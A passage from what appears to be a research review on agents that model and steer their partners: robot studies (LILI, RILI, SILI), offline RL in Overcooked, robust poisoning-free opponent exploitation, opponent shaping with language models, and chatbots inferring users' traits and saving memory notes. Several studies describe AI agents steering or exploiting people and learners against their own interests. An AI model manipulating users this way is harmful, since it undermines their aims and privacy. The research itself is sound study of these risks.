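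LILI then controlled the blocker in a real game of air hockey between two robot arms. The striker followed a script, aiming left, middle or right and always away from where the blocker had last been. The blocker earned 1 point for each block and 1 more if the striker had aimed left. A blocker moving at random blocked 18% of shots. One trained with soft actor-critic learned to guard one half of the table and blocked 44% of the last 100 shots, while LILI blocked 91%.

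Most of that improvement comes from predicting the striker. The evidence for steering is that the striker shot left 41% of the time against full LILI, but chose the three directions equally often against short-sighted LILI. The striker's script never repeats a direction, so even perfect steering could not have raised the share of left shots above 50%. The average reward per shot rose from 1.0 to 1.15.

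A human expert then took the striker's place, practised for ten minutes and took 40 shots at each of two blockers, aiming away from the last block as the scripted striker had. Short-sighted LILI stopped 29 of 40 shots and soft actor-critic stopped 18. The gap is sizeable, but it comes from one player who used the same rule as the script.

Full LILI, the version that steers, was too brittle to play against people. It had learned to block with the edges of its paddle, which worked against a robot's precise shots but failed more often against a person's imperfect ones. The researchers had planned a study with at least ten participants, but pandemic lab restrictions left time only for a pilot. LILI therefore steered only scripted opponents, and its one result with a person is about prediction rather than steering.

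### Paying the agent to keep its partner stable

*Influencing Towards Stable Multi-Agent Interactions* (Wang, Shih and colleagues, 2021) argues that carefully nudging a partner between strategies is often too hard to learn, because the agent has to model how the partner changes and also learn a good response to every strategy. It is easier to get the partner to settle on one strategy and learn to respond to that. In the paper's example, two volleyball players hesitate over a ball that lands between them. If one visibly steps back, the other knows to go for it, and they have a convention.

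Their method, SILI, keeps LILI's encoder and decoder but adds an explicit reward for stability:

R = (1 − β) · R_task − β · d(zᵢ, zᵢ₋₁)

Here d is the distance between the agent's last two estimates of the partner's strategy, and β is the weight on stability. When β = 0, the objective includes only the task.

Wang and colleagues tested SILI on seven simulated tasks. In one, the agent has to reach the right destination, guided by coded messages from a speaker that knows the destination. If the agent passes close to the speaker, the speaker keeps its code. Otherwise it picks a new one at random. SILI learned to make this detour and scored better than an agent that was told the speaker's current code. LILI also began to make the detour after about 1,250 interactions, but gave it up because its task reward had dropped.

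LILI's failure in this task shows a limit of the discount-factor example. The threshold of 1/3 marks when steering would increase the total discounted reward, but a learner may not discover that it does. An agent that learns by trial and error may give up on steering because the losses come before the gains. The stability reward gets SILI past that stage, but it also means that the designers chose influence as a goal, rather than leaving it to arise from the task alone.

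SILI's partners were all scripts, and Wang and colleagues left tests with people to future work. The scripts also had stable strategies built in. A person may have no stable strategy, or may find it irritating to be kept in one.

### Steering people who follow different rules

LILI and SILI assume that the way a partner reacts never changes. But people react differently from each other, and the way one person reacts may change over time. *RILI* (Parekh, Habibian and Losey, 2022) therefore lets the encoder read the last four interactions instead of one, which shows how the partner responds to the agent and not just how the partner behaved once. For unfamiliar partners, a variant called RILI-Transfer keeps the policy fixed and retrains only the encoder and decoder. It then searches trajectories that worked with earlier partners and repeats the one with the highest predicted reward.

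Eighteen people tested this with a robot arm. In each round, the robot pushed four coloured blocks across a table, some closer to the person than others, and the person stacked them into a tower. Participants were not told the robot's target tower, only a building rule, such as working from the top down or from the ends in. The robot had to learn which arrangement of blocks would lead each person to build the target. Within 35 rounds, people were building towers much closer to the target with RILI-Transfer than with SILI, which often left all the blocks at similar distances, so that people stacked them more or less at random.

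This is a simple form of tailored influence, because the same tower requires a different arrangement for a person with a different rule. The approach also worked for people who built from the ends in, a rule the robot had never encountered in training. But the researchers assigned the rules, and the participants had no reason to care which tower they built. The robot had to infer each person's rule and choose an arrangement to suit it, without having to change anyone's mind or overcome resistance. The sample was also small, with 18 people spread across two algorithms and three building rules.

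*Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans* (Parekh and Losey, 2022) tested a robot with people who had a reason to resist it. In a game of tag, 22 participants chose where to hide on a circle, and a virtual robot that could not see them tried to end up nearby. The robot started with no training and kept learning from one participant to the next, over 15,000 rounds. RILI caught people 37% more often than LILI did.

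The robot always started in the upper half of the circle, so it did better when people hid there. Someone hiding at random would be there half the time. Over the last 1,000 rounds, people playing against RILI hid in the upper half significantly more often than people playing against LILI. This is the best evidence in this line of work that a learned latent strategy can steer people against their own aims. However, 15,000 rounds divided among 22 people is about 680 each, so the last 1,000 rounds come from only one or two players. The result shows that this steering can happen, but it is weak evidence of how often it would.

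In a second study, 11 people were each paired with a robot arm. In every round, the person and the robot each picked one of five blocks, and the robot earned more the closer its choice was to the person's. Parekh and Losey first trained the robot for 10,000 rounds with simulated people, some of whom copied its last choice while others avoided or ignored it. Over 30 rounds with each participant, RILI then matched the person's choice more often than LILI did for 10 of the 11. LILI reached for the middle block 86.7% of the time, which keeps the average distance small for a robot that can't predict the person.

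RILI also earned a bonus whenever the person took the block on the far right, which was easiest for the arm to reach. If RILI had steered people, they should have chosen that block unusually often. Parekh and Losey report only a combined figure for the two end blocks, which people chose 41% of the time, close to the 40% expected if they chose evenly among the five blocks. The study is therefore stronger evidence that RILI can predict people than that it can steer them. Two participants who tried to help LILI by copying it ended up choosing the middle block, which shows that people can also follow a robot that has learned nothing about them.

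### Learning to influence people from recordings

An agent that learns by trial and error needs many interactions, and its early attempts may annoy or endanger people. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) avoids this by training the agent on recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked. The recordings needn't contain any successful influence. In one game, a player picks up a plate by mistake and puts it down on a counter. In another, a player notices a plate nearby and picks it up. An agent that estimates the value of each situation can combine the two and learn that putting a plate next to a partner may get the partner to serve the soup.

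Hong and colleagues tested the trained agents with ten people. In one kitchen, the agent earned double if its human partner delivered the soup, although people played as if all deliveries were equal. The agent put a plate near its partner and went to fetch ingredients. The partner then dropped an onion and served the soup. The researchers confirmed that this sequence did not occur in the recordings. The agent also scored better than agents that imitated the recorded players.

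A second set of experiments added a latent strategy, z. Unlike LILI, the agent updates its estimate of z at every step from the recent history, so it can detect a change of plan mid-game. Soups made only of tomatoes were worth double, but people tended to use onions. The agent learned to block the way to the onions, but only while its partner seemed to be heading for them. Once the partner turned towards the tomatoes, the agent went back to its own work. It scored higher than both a version of LILI adapted to recorded data and an agent that received the same history but had no separate training objective for learning the partner's strategy.

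An agent might score higher with people because it changed their behaviour or just because it played better. To test this, Hong and colleagues paired every agent with a script that always fetched onions and could not be influenced. All the agents then did about equally well, so the advantage with people probably came from changes in what the people did. They also report that scores were much higher in the last 100 steps of a game than in the first 100, but this is weaker evidence of influence because people get used to a game and no soup is ready at the start.

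The tomato bonus was part of the agent's objective but not its partners'. Hong and colleagues therefore call influence a double-edged sword. An agent that knows more than its partner can act as a coach, but one with the wrong objective can raise its own score while making people perform worse.

### When influence wears off

In the discount-factor example, the partner switches once and does not switch back. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, tested how people respond over 36 encounters to a car designed to influence them. The car earned reward for slowing the human driver down. It assumed that the driver would always choose the best reply to its move, for example by yielding when it cut in, and did not learn a latent strategy.

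This worked at first, but by the end the 45 online participants chose to pass the car significantly more often than at the start, and 10 people in a driving simulator got further along the road. General improvement at driving is an unlikely explanation, because the simulator group had practised without the car until they reached expert scores. They had learned to anticipate the car. The exception was the roundabout, where online participants rarely yielded even at the beginning.

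Sagheb and colleagues attribute the decline to a fixed model of the person. LILI allows the driver's strategy to change but not the way in which it changes. Their framework adds another hidden variable, φ, for the person's current way of adapting:

z′ = g(s, a, b, z, φ) and φ′ = k(s, a, b, φ)

As before, a is the robot's action and b is the person's, while g and k are the rules for how z and φ change. A driver might yield to a car that cuts in (g), but become the kind of driver who speeds up after the car has cut in many times (k). If φ can't change in response to the robot, the framework reduces to methods like LILI. The full framework influenced its partner more often than RILI did in all three simulated tasks, each with 50 scripted humans who met the robot 100 times.

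The researchers ran two studies with people, but compared the framework only with game-theoretic robots, not with RILI. In one study, 11 people repeatedly crossed paths with a drone that tried to make them wait. The drone used a simplified version of the framework that rewarded it for keeping the person unsure of its aims. In practice, it switched at random between backing off early and late. It spent significantly less time retreating than a drone that always backed off at the same distance.

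In the other study, 20 people drove alongside a simulated car, with 60 encounters for each of three controllers. Even towards the end, the car using the full framework still slowed drivers on the highway and crossed ahead of them at the intersection. An ordinary game-theoretic car lost its influence, as did one with random noise added to its movements, so noise alone doesn't explain the result. Participants found the framework's car the hardest to predict and felt they had to change their own driving more.

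The car therefore stayed influential partly because it was hard to anticipate. Sagheb and colleagues define a robot's policy as influential if it earns the robot more reward than its original policy would and the person behaves differently as a result. A policy can meet this definition without benefiting the person. Here the participants scored points for progress along the road, so they scored lower when the car succeeded in slowing them.

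### Steering a person to find out what they want

In all these experiments, the agent learns about its partner in order to steer it. The robot in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) instead steers people so that it can learn their goals. It starts from a known list of goals and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule, as in the previous section, rather than learning a latent strategy. In effect, it looks for situations in which people with different goals would behave differently, whereas the car that never brakes hard can't tell followers from overtakers.

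They call such a situation a critical decision point and score each state s by how much the possible goals disagree about the person's next action:

M(s) = Σ D(πᵢ(· | s), πⱼ(· | s)), summed over all pairs of goals i and j

D measures how much two sets of action probabilities differ, and πᵢ gives the probabilities for someone pursuing goal i. If people would fetch a bowl next whatever their goal, M is zero and the robot learns nothing from watching the person. The robot plans several moves ahead and balances the information it expects to gain against progress on the task.

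In a kitchen with up to 30 possible meals, this led the robot to do the jobs that most recipes share and leave the distinctive ones to the person. When the person was making a kale and tomato smoothie, the robot fetched yogurt and water, and the person's choice of ingredients soon revealed the recipe. The robot took one unnecessary step, while three other methods took between seven and ten. One of those methods, which tried to gain as much information as possible at every step, fetched an onion that the smoothie didn't need.

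Ghose and colleagues also used the approach in a game of hide-and-seek, where the hider has good reason to conceal its plan. The seeker tried to drive the hider towards places where escape routes diverge, and in simulation it caught the hider sooner than seekers that explored at random or just chased it. In the demonstrations with real robots, one of the researchers played the human in both tasks, so the demonstrations don't show how readily an unsuspecting person would reveal a goal.

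## What happens when the partner adapts to being modelled

An agent that acts on a model of its partner becomes easier to exploit. Suppose the partner in a game of rock-paper-scissors seems to choose rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each. If a win is worth 1, a tie 0 and a loss −1, the agent can earn 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per round on average by always playing paper. But if the partner notices and switches to scissors, the agent loses 1 every round. The partner may even have played rock on purpose to get the agent to play paper.

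The agent can avoid the risk by playing the game's equilibrium strategy, which chooses each move with probability 1/3 and earns 0 on average whatever the partner does. It can also compromise by playing paper with probability w and the equilibrium strategy otherwise. On average, this earns 0.25w per round while the partner's habit lasts and loses w per round at worst, so a smaller w shrinks the gain and the risk in the same proportion. If the partner will either keep its habit or switch to scissors, the agent should set w above zero only if it is more than 80% sure the habit will continue.

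### Limiting the damage from a wrong model

The agent can get more for the same risk if it chooses the whole mixture with both possibilities in mind.

| Strategy | Average if the habit lasts | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0 | 0 |
| Paper with w = 1/3, otherwise equilibrium | 0.08 | −0.33 |
| Paper two-thirds of the time, rock one-third | 0.17 | −0.33 |
| Always paper | 0.25 | −1 |

The mixture of paper and rock leaves out scissors, which loses to the partner's favourite move, rock. Including rock protects against the partner switching to scissors. The mixture earns twice as much as the simple compromise and can't lose more.

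*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) gives a general method for finding such mixtures, called restricted Nash responses. The agent imagines a partner who must follow the model with probability p and is otherwise free to do whatever hurts the agent most, then finds an equilibrium of this modified game. The agent sets p according to how far it trusts its model. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the method gives the equilibrium strategy if p is below 2/3, the mixture of paper and rock if p is between 2/3 and 8/9, and always paper if p is above 8/9. Johanson and colleagues prove that no strategy with an equal or smaller worst-case loss earns more against the modelled partner than a restricted Nash response does.

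They tested the method in two-player Texas hold'em poker, against programs of varying strength. They measured winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand; a player who always folds loses 750. To model a program, they counted its choices over about five million hands. The table shows the results for three strategies, two of them designed to beat a weak program called A60.

| Strategy | Winnings from A60 | Worst result against another program | Average over eight programs |
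|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to A60 | 2,170 | −701 | −142 |
| Near-equilibrium | 93 | 0 | 56 |
| Restricted Nash response to A60 | 582 | −45 | 78 |

The best response lost to every program except its target. The restricted response won almost three-quarters less from A60 than the best response did, but stayed close to break-even or better against every other program. Johanson and colleagues also built players that switched between four counter-strategies during a match. Against two competition programs that nobody had modelled, the player that switched between restricted responses won more than the near-equilibrium program, while the one that switched between best responses did poorly.

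An agent that uses a restricted response can still lose, but it controls by how much. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) studies a stricter standard for repeated games. The agent may exploit its partner only if it still expects to earn at least the value of the game, which is the amount that equilibrium play guarantees. In rock-paper-scissors, this rules out exploitation entirely. Equilibrium play has an expected payoff of exactly 0 whatever the partner plays, so the agent never builds up a surplus to risk. Lucky wins don't count as surplus, because they don't indicate what the agent can expect to earn.

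Other games do allow safe exploitation. Suppose the partner had a fourth move that loses 1 to every move the agent can make. Each time the partner made that mistake, the agent would be 1 ahead of the value of the game, and could risk that 1 by playing paper for a round.

This standard requires the agent to know an equilibrium, and Jeary and Turrini (2023) note in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* that the successful applications have been to small games. In large poker games, even the best strategies are approximations that a perfect opponent could beat. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) therefore propose a looser standard in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*. This standard, "adaptation safety", requires only that adapting to an opponent not make the agent more exploitable than it already was.

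*Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* takes another approach, based on statistics. Its method keeps a set of strategies that very probably includes the partner's real one, and exploits the partner more as observations accumulate. It was designed for repeated games and also helped a table-tennis robot prepare its returns. But past observations only narrow down the partner's strategy if the partner keeps using it.

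All these methods come from zero-sum games, where the partner gains whatever the agent loses. Damer and Gini, in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, extend the approach to other games by letting the agent set both its confidence in the prediction and the risk it will accept. But outside zero-sum games, the partner may have no reason to inflict the worst case, and guarding against it can greatly reduce the agent's payoff. For example, suppose mutual cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 0. Always defecting offers the best guarantee, since the agent never earns less than 0, but it gives up the 1 that mutual cooperation would bring.

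### Shaping how a partner learns

If the partner adapts to the agent, the agent can try to influence how the partner adapts. LILI did this with partners that changed their strategy by a fixed rule, and *opponent shaping* does it with partners that are learning from rewards.

An ordinary learner adjusts its parameters θ₁ to increase its expected return V₁(θ₁, θ₂), and treats the partner's parameters θ₂ as fixed. Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, assumes instead that the partner is about to take a learning step:

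increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = α · ∂V₂/∂θ₂

Here V₂ is the partner's expected return and α is the size of its learning step. The step depends on θ₁ because the partner's return depends on how the agent behaves. For example, if the agent retaliates against defection, defecting brings the partner a lower return, so its next step moves it towards cooperation. LOLA agents that played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against each other learned tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move.

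*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) describes LOLA's main weaknesses. LOLA has to know the partner's learning rule, relies on noisy estimates of second derivatives, and considers only its immediate effect on the partner's learning. A 2022 method called M-FOS avoids these problems by treating each whole game as a single move in a longer game. The partner updates its strategy between games, and the shaper learns by trial and error which behaviour leads to updates that benefit the shaper. M-FOS needs one agent to play and another to direct it. SHAPER, from 2024, combines the two in a recurrent network whose internal memory carries over from game to game.

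Transformers have no such memory, so Garcia Segura and colleagues put the information in the prompt. Their method, ShapeLLM, gives the model the moves from the last round and a running count of past outcomes, such as how often both players cooperated. Both players were copies of Gemma 2, a Google model with two billion parameters. The partner updated its weights after every game of 20 rounds. The shaper updated only after five games, to increase its total reward over the five, so it could benefit from changes in the partner that took several games to raise the shaper's reward.

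The experiments covered five games. In matching pennies, one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. In chicken, a player does best by driving straight when the other swerves, but both do very badly if neither swerves. In a stag hunt, both players do best by hunting the stag together, but a player who hunts it alone gets less than by hunting hares. The table shows average rewards per round after training.

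| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the last game, the shaper received extra reward for mutual cooperation. Its 5.88 includes that bonus, but the partner's 2.86 doesn't, so the partner did gain from being shaped. In the stag hunt, every pair with a shaper learned to hunt the stag without a bonus, while nine in ten pairs of ordinary learners settled for hares. The same training method therefore helped or harmed the partner depending on the shaper's reward.

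The exploited partners played badly. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, always defecting would have earned the partner at least 1 per round, ten times what it got. In matching pennies, the two outcomes in which the shaper won occurred equally often. The partner must therefore have shown heads and tails about equally often, as in the equilibrium strategy, but in an order that the shaper could predict almost perfectly. The partner could have avoided exploitation entirely by tossing a coin each round.

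These results show that a shaper can lead a simple learner into a losing strategy, but not that it could do the same to a partner that can work out the payoff it can guarantee itself. The partners saw only the last round, and every player chose between two single-word moves. The shaper had more information, but Garcia Segura and colleagues found that this was not enough by itself. An agent that received a summary of past moves but trained like an ordinary learner did not achieve the same exploitation.

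### How mutual extortion can lead to cooperation

ShapeLLM assigns one player to shape and the other to be shaped. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents that both shape and are shaped, and the agents ended up cooperating.

Their explanation depends on *extortion*, a type of strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. An extortioner cooperates just enough to make cooperation worthwhile for its partner, but keeps most of the benefit. The game here is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays each player 1 and mutual defection 0, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. Suppose a player chooses its next move as follows:

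| What happened last round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 80% |
| Only the partner cooperated | 50% |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 30% |
| Neither cooperated | 0% |

A partner who always defects ends up earning 0 per round. One who always cooperates earns about 0.43, while the extortioner earns about 1.29. The extortioner's rule gives it three times its partner's long-run average whatever the partner does. The extortioner relies on the partner to work out that giving in earns more than defecting.

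Weis and colleagues trained small recurrent networks on games of 100 rounds. In half the games, an agent played another learning agent, and in the other half it played a fixed strategy drawn at random. Each fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Nobody told the agents which kind of partner they had, so they had to infer it from the moves.

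The agents learned to cooperate with each other under both A2C, a standard reinforcement learning method, and Predictive Policy Improvement. The latter trains a network to predict the whole course of a game, then uses it to simulate the next 15 rounds and favour the actions with better results. To find out why cooperation emerged, the researchers recreated the process in stages.

1. *Learning to adapt.* They trained an agent only against the random fixed strategies. It learned to identify its partner during the game and to switch to the best response, without any change to its weights. This is in-context inference. The transformers that Jing and colleagues tested in Overcooked failed to do this, but here a partner's entire strategy came down to five numbers.

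2. *Becoming vulnerable.* They froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort it. An agent that looks for the best response to whatever it meets will also find the best response to an extortioner, which is to cooperate on unfair terms.

3. *Extorting each other.* They then trained two extortioners against each other. Each responded to the other's pressure by cooperating more within the game, and the weight updates reinforced the change from one game to the next. Two players who rigidly followed the rule in the table would instead get stuck in mutual defection, earning 0 each. Either could do better by giving in, which is why learning can pull both of them towards cooperation.

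4. *Keeping the pressure on.* In the full mixture of partners, the fixed strategies force the agents to go on adapting, so they remain open to extortion and the pressure to cooperate continues.

The researchers then told each agent before a game who its partner was, giving it the five probabilities for a fixed strategy or a marker for another learner. With this information, the agents changed from cooperation to mutual defection.

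Cooperation here depends on the agents' need to learn about each other from their moves, whereas in the example from Dafoe and colleagues, in which two researchers choose a problem, knowing the partner's preferences made cooperation possible. An agent that receives a marker identifying its partner as a learner can develop a separate policy for learners, and that policy doesn't have to respond to what the partner does. An extortioner can't put pressure on an agent that doesn't respond. Each agent then faces what is effectively a fixed partner, and defecting against a partner who won't retaliate always earns a higher reward. Without the marker, an agent can't tell at the start whether it has met another learner or a fixed strategy that rewards cooperation, so it has to stay responsive to both.

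Removing the fixed strategies also led to defection, because agents that only met other learners had no reason to develop a general ability to adapt. The two tests support the explanation well, at least for this game. The process was less reliable with A2C, where some pairs began to cooperate in the third stage and later went back to defecting. Weis and colleagues expect the result to carry over to language models, which also adapt in context and train on varied material, but they did not test any.

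Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, use a partner model to encourage cooperation more directly. From the partner's past behaviour, the agent infers a latent vector and uses it to predict how the partner will respond to each action the agent might take. It then scores the action from both sides:

Q_C(s, a, b) = Q(s, a, b) + α · Q(s, b̂, a)

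Q(s, a, b) is the agent's estimate of what it will earn if it plays a and the partner plays b, and b̂ is the predicted response to a. The last term swaps the players' places to estimate what the agent would earn in the partner's position, and α now sets the weight of that estimate. Changing the plus sign to a minus produces a policy that punishes the partner. The agent moves between the two policies depending on whether the partner cooperates, much as tit-for-tat does.

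A single agent of this kind could get ordinary learners to cooperate when they would otherwise have defected. It never sees the partner's rewards, but it assumes that the partner has the same available actions as it does and ranks the outcomes the same way. If the partner wants something quite different, the agent will draw the wrong conclusions when it puts itself in the partner's place.

### Whether language models can infer an opponent that adapts

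In these experiments, agents trained on the task for thousands of games, but a language model facing a new opponent usually has only the record of the current interaction. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) tested how well models infer an opponent's strategy in this situation in *Beyond Successful Play*, using a simple form of hide-and-seek. Each round, both players choose one of two places. The seeker earns 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they differ, and the hider's payoffs are the reverse.

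The opponents were programs that reason about the other player to different depths. ToM0 (for "theory of mind") learns how often the other player chooses each place. ToM1 assumes it faces a learner like ToM0 and predicts what that learner will do. ToM2 goes one level further. Simpler opponents included one that repeats a winning move and changes after a loss. Because the opponents were programs, the researchers knew two hidden quantities at every step: the opponent's belief about what the model would do next, and the probability of each of the opponent's own moves. They could therefore measure separately whether a model won, whether it predicted the opponent's moves and whether it knew what the opponent believed.

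Winning was a poor guide to how accurately a model predicted. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, on examples of good moves. Over 50 rounds against ToM2, the seeker's average score was −13.5 before this training and +2.3 after it, while the hider's improved from −14.4 to −1.2. They also fine-tuned a version that wrote out its prediction before moving, and it too scored better in both roles. But on recorded games, that version's predictions had a mean squared error of 0.131, compared with 0.052 for answering 50% every time.

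A model can win with bad predictions because the game has only two moves. If the opponent will choose the first place with probability 0.55, a model that predicts 0.95 makes the right choice, although its squared error is 0.16. Predicting 0.5 has a squared error of 0.0025 but gives no reason to choose either place. So a better score shows that the model's choices improved, though the improvement may come from a useful habit rather than accurate predictions of the opponent.

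Such habits can be narrow. Another version of the model, trained with reinforcement learning, scored +38.3 as seeker and +33.4 as hider against the opponent that repeats winning moves. But it roughly broke even against ToM2, and it lost to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in both roles.

Xie, Zhao and Wilson also trained Qwen to predict the opponent's probabilities directly. This worked well when the prompt described the opponent's type and settings, with an error of about 0.012, but the error rose to 0.052 on the same decisions without the description. They then trained the model further, leaving the description out of half the examples. On prompts without the description, the error was about a third lower than after the same amount of further training that always included it. The improvement was uneven, and predictions of ToM0 got worse.

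They then tested whether GPT-5.4, a much more capable model, had the same difficulty. It could do the necessary reasoning when given the opponent's exact rules, and 52 of its 54 predictions of the opponent's next move were within 0.001 of the true probability. Without the rules or the opponent's identity, it had to infer the opponent's beliefs from the moves, and its estimates had an error of 0.027, compared with 0.013 for a constant guess of 50%. Asking it to state the opponent's belief before predicting a move did not reliably improve the results.

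The clearest test changed only what the prompt said the opponent believed. GPT-5.4 chose the best move in 36 of 54 decisions when given its own estimate of that belief, and in 52 when given the true belief. Beliefs taken from other games did not help in the same way, so the improvement depended on the belief being correct.

Using a belief takes only one simple rule in this game, however. A hider that thinks the seeker will look in the first place will probably choose the second, so the test doesn't show that GPT-5.4 could use a correct belief in a more complicated setting. Its failure to infer the belief may also be partly due to the short record, which can fit several kinds of opponent. But a predictor that the researchers trained on other games predicted the opponent's actions from the same moves with an error of 0.019, compared with 0.059 for GPT-5.4. The record therefore contained useful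 information that GPT-5.4 missed, although the predictor's training gave it an advantage. The belief test covered only six games, and newer models may do better.

### What explicit opponent models add

If language models use information about an opponent better than they infer it, software around the model could do some of the inference. In *SOM* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the model builds a diagram of how its opponent decides, starting with arrows from what the players can observe to the opponent's action. After each round, the model suggests what the opponent might have been thinking, and the software adds these suggestions as intermediate steps, keeping the most frequent ones. To predict the opponent's next action, the model works through the diagram one step at a time, using examples of reasoning that led to earlier correct predictions.

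The researchers tested this with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. In one game, each player names a number from 1 to 100, and whoever comes closest to 80% of the average wins. SOM won 53% of the time on average across seven sets of opponents, compared with 45% for the best alternative, a prompting method in which the model reasons about what the others expect it to do. The next table shows the results against one opponent as the researchers added the parts of SOM.

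| Version | Prediction error | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Language model only | 43.0% | 4% |
| With a fixed diagram | 30.4% | 19% |
| With intermediate steps | 27.1% | 51% |
| With less useful steps removed | 26.9% | 54% |
| With examples of past reasoning | 25.3% | 61% |

Here prediction and winning improve together, which is better evidence of opponent modelling than wins alone, but they don't improve in proportion. The fixed diagram improved prediction by far the most, while the intermediate steps increased wins the most. Only the closest number wins, so a small improvement in prediction may be enough to overtake the other players. But the intermediate steps may also have helped the model choose its own number in some other way.

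The finished diagram also helped weaker models. Llama 3 8B won 7% of its games with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 31% with a diagram and examples that GPT-4o had built from games against the same opponent. This fits the hide-and-seek finding that models can use information about an opponent that they could not have inferred as well themselves. But in the main comparisons, Cao and colleagues fixed the diagram after five practice games, and the players carried over nothing new from one test game to the next, so these results provide little evidence about opponents that change their strategy in response.

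Negotiation is a harder test. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had pairs of language models bargain over the same kind of sale 20 times. The seller's cost was 43 and the buyer's budget was 63, and neither knew the other's figure. Both had the record of all their earlier negotiations in the prompt, but this was usually not enough for two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash to improve. Their results in the last five negotiations were mostly about the same as in the first five.

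The next version of the agent adds a second model that reads the history, summarises the opponent's habits and plays the opponent's part. Before each turn, the agent drafts five messages, each using a different strategy. It simulates the rest of the negotiation after each one and sends the message that led to the best deal. This adapts fictitious play, a classic method in which a player responds to the average of its opponent's past behaviour.

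Simulation improved results for Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.3, both as buyer and as seller, but some of that improvement came from having five messages to choose from. In a comparison version, a model rated the candidate messages without simulating the opponent. With Qwen3 as buyer, simulation raised the reward by 10.0 and rating raised it by 4.1. With Qwen3 as seller, however, the gains were 18.5 and 18.1, so simulating the opponent added almost nothing.

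Comparing the simulated opponent with the real one gives more direct evidence that the model was learning about its opponent. As the history grew, the simulation more often matched the real opponent on which message would lead to the best deal. A higher reward alone could not have shown this. When the model was asked to do everything in a single chain of reasoning, including the simulation, the gains in the sale game were smaller.

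If a player using fictitious play also adds a suitable amount of randomness to its choices, it is mathematically guaranteed to do about as well over many rounds as the best single strategy would have done against the moves its opponent actually made. However, a different strategy might have led the opponent to make different moves, and opponent shaping takes advantage of this. Liu and colleagues tested their method against opponents that were also adapting, including some that used published methods for learning from past negotiations, and it still improved. In another game, where two agents trade resources that they value differently, the pair's combined gain was highest when both agents simulated each other.

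## What language models infer about the person they are talking to

In the hide-and-seek tests, GPT-5.4 had little information beyond a record of moves between two places. People who write to a chatbot give it much more through their wording, choice of topic and whatever they mention about their lives.

### Where the information comes from

Users themselves supply much of the information a language model has about them, mostly in passing while explaining what they need. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) analysed ChatGPT histories donated by people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. About a third of the 1.24 million messages contained personal information. Of those messages, 25% concerned work or education, while only 1.5% gave an age and 0.3% a gender.

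Users' wording and choice of topic can reveal things about them even when they say nothing about themselves. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an online comment about getting stuck at an intersection, waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the writer came from Melbourne, where drivers make hook turns, an association it learned in training.

Training can also store a person's writing style in a model's weights. Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*, trained eight separate versions of GPT-2, an early language model, each on the books of one author. Each model then predicted unseen text by its own author better than text by the others, although it had been trained only to predict words. The experiment did not test how well a large commercial model, which trains on vast numbers of authors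 at once, keeps their styles apart.

A language model can receive information about the user before the user types anything. Claude Code puts the user's e-mail address into the context, and software may also add file and folder names. A folder called anna_kowalska_thesis suggests a name, a nationality and an occupation. In an early run for *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) noticed that Claude Code quoted the account holder's e-mail address when attributing a text that this person had written. They therefore ran nearly all their experiments through a direct connection to the models, which leaves out account details.

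ChatGPT can carry information from one conversation to the next by calling a tool that saves short notes about things that may be useful later, such as the user's fear of failure in big career decisions. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 of these notes from 80 users. For 96% of them, the user had not asked ChatGPT to remember anything. The study searched for words like "remember" and "save", so it may have missed requests phrased differently, but *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports almost the same share, 95%, for 7,051 memory updates. About half of the notes in the first study described the user's state of mind, such as wishes, beliefs or fears. The researchers could trace 84% directly to what the user had said.

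### How accurately text reveals traits

Staab and colleagues ran the first broad test of how well language models infer personal traits from what people write. They gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight traits. GPT-4, the best of them, was right on its first guess 85.5% of the time, at about a hundredth of the cost of human readers. A guess counted as right if it matched the label chosen by the researchers, who had read the same comments but could also see which forums they came from and, in the hardest cases, search the web. The score counts only labels the researchers were fairly sure of, so it leaves out traits that a careful reader couldn't detect.

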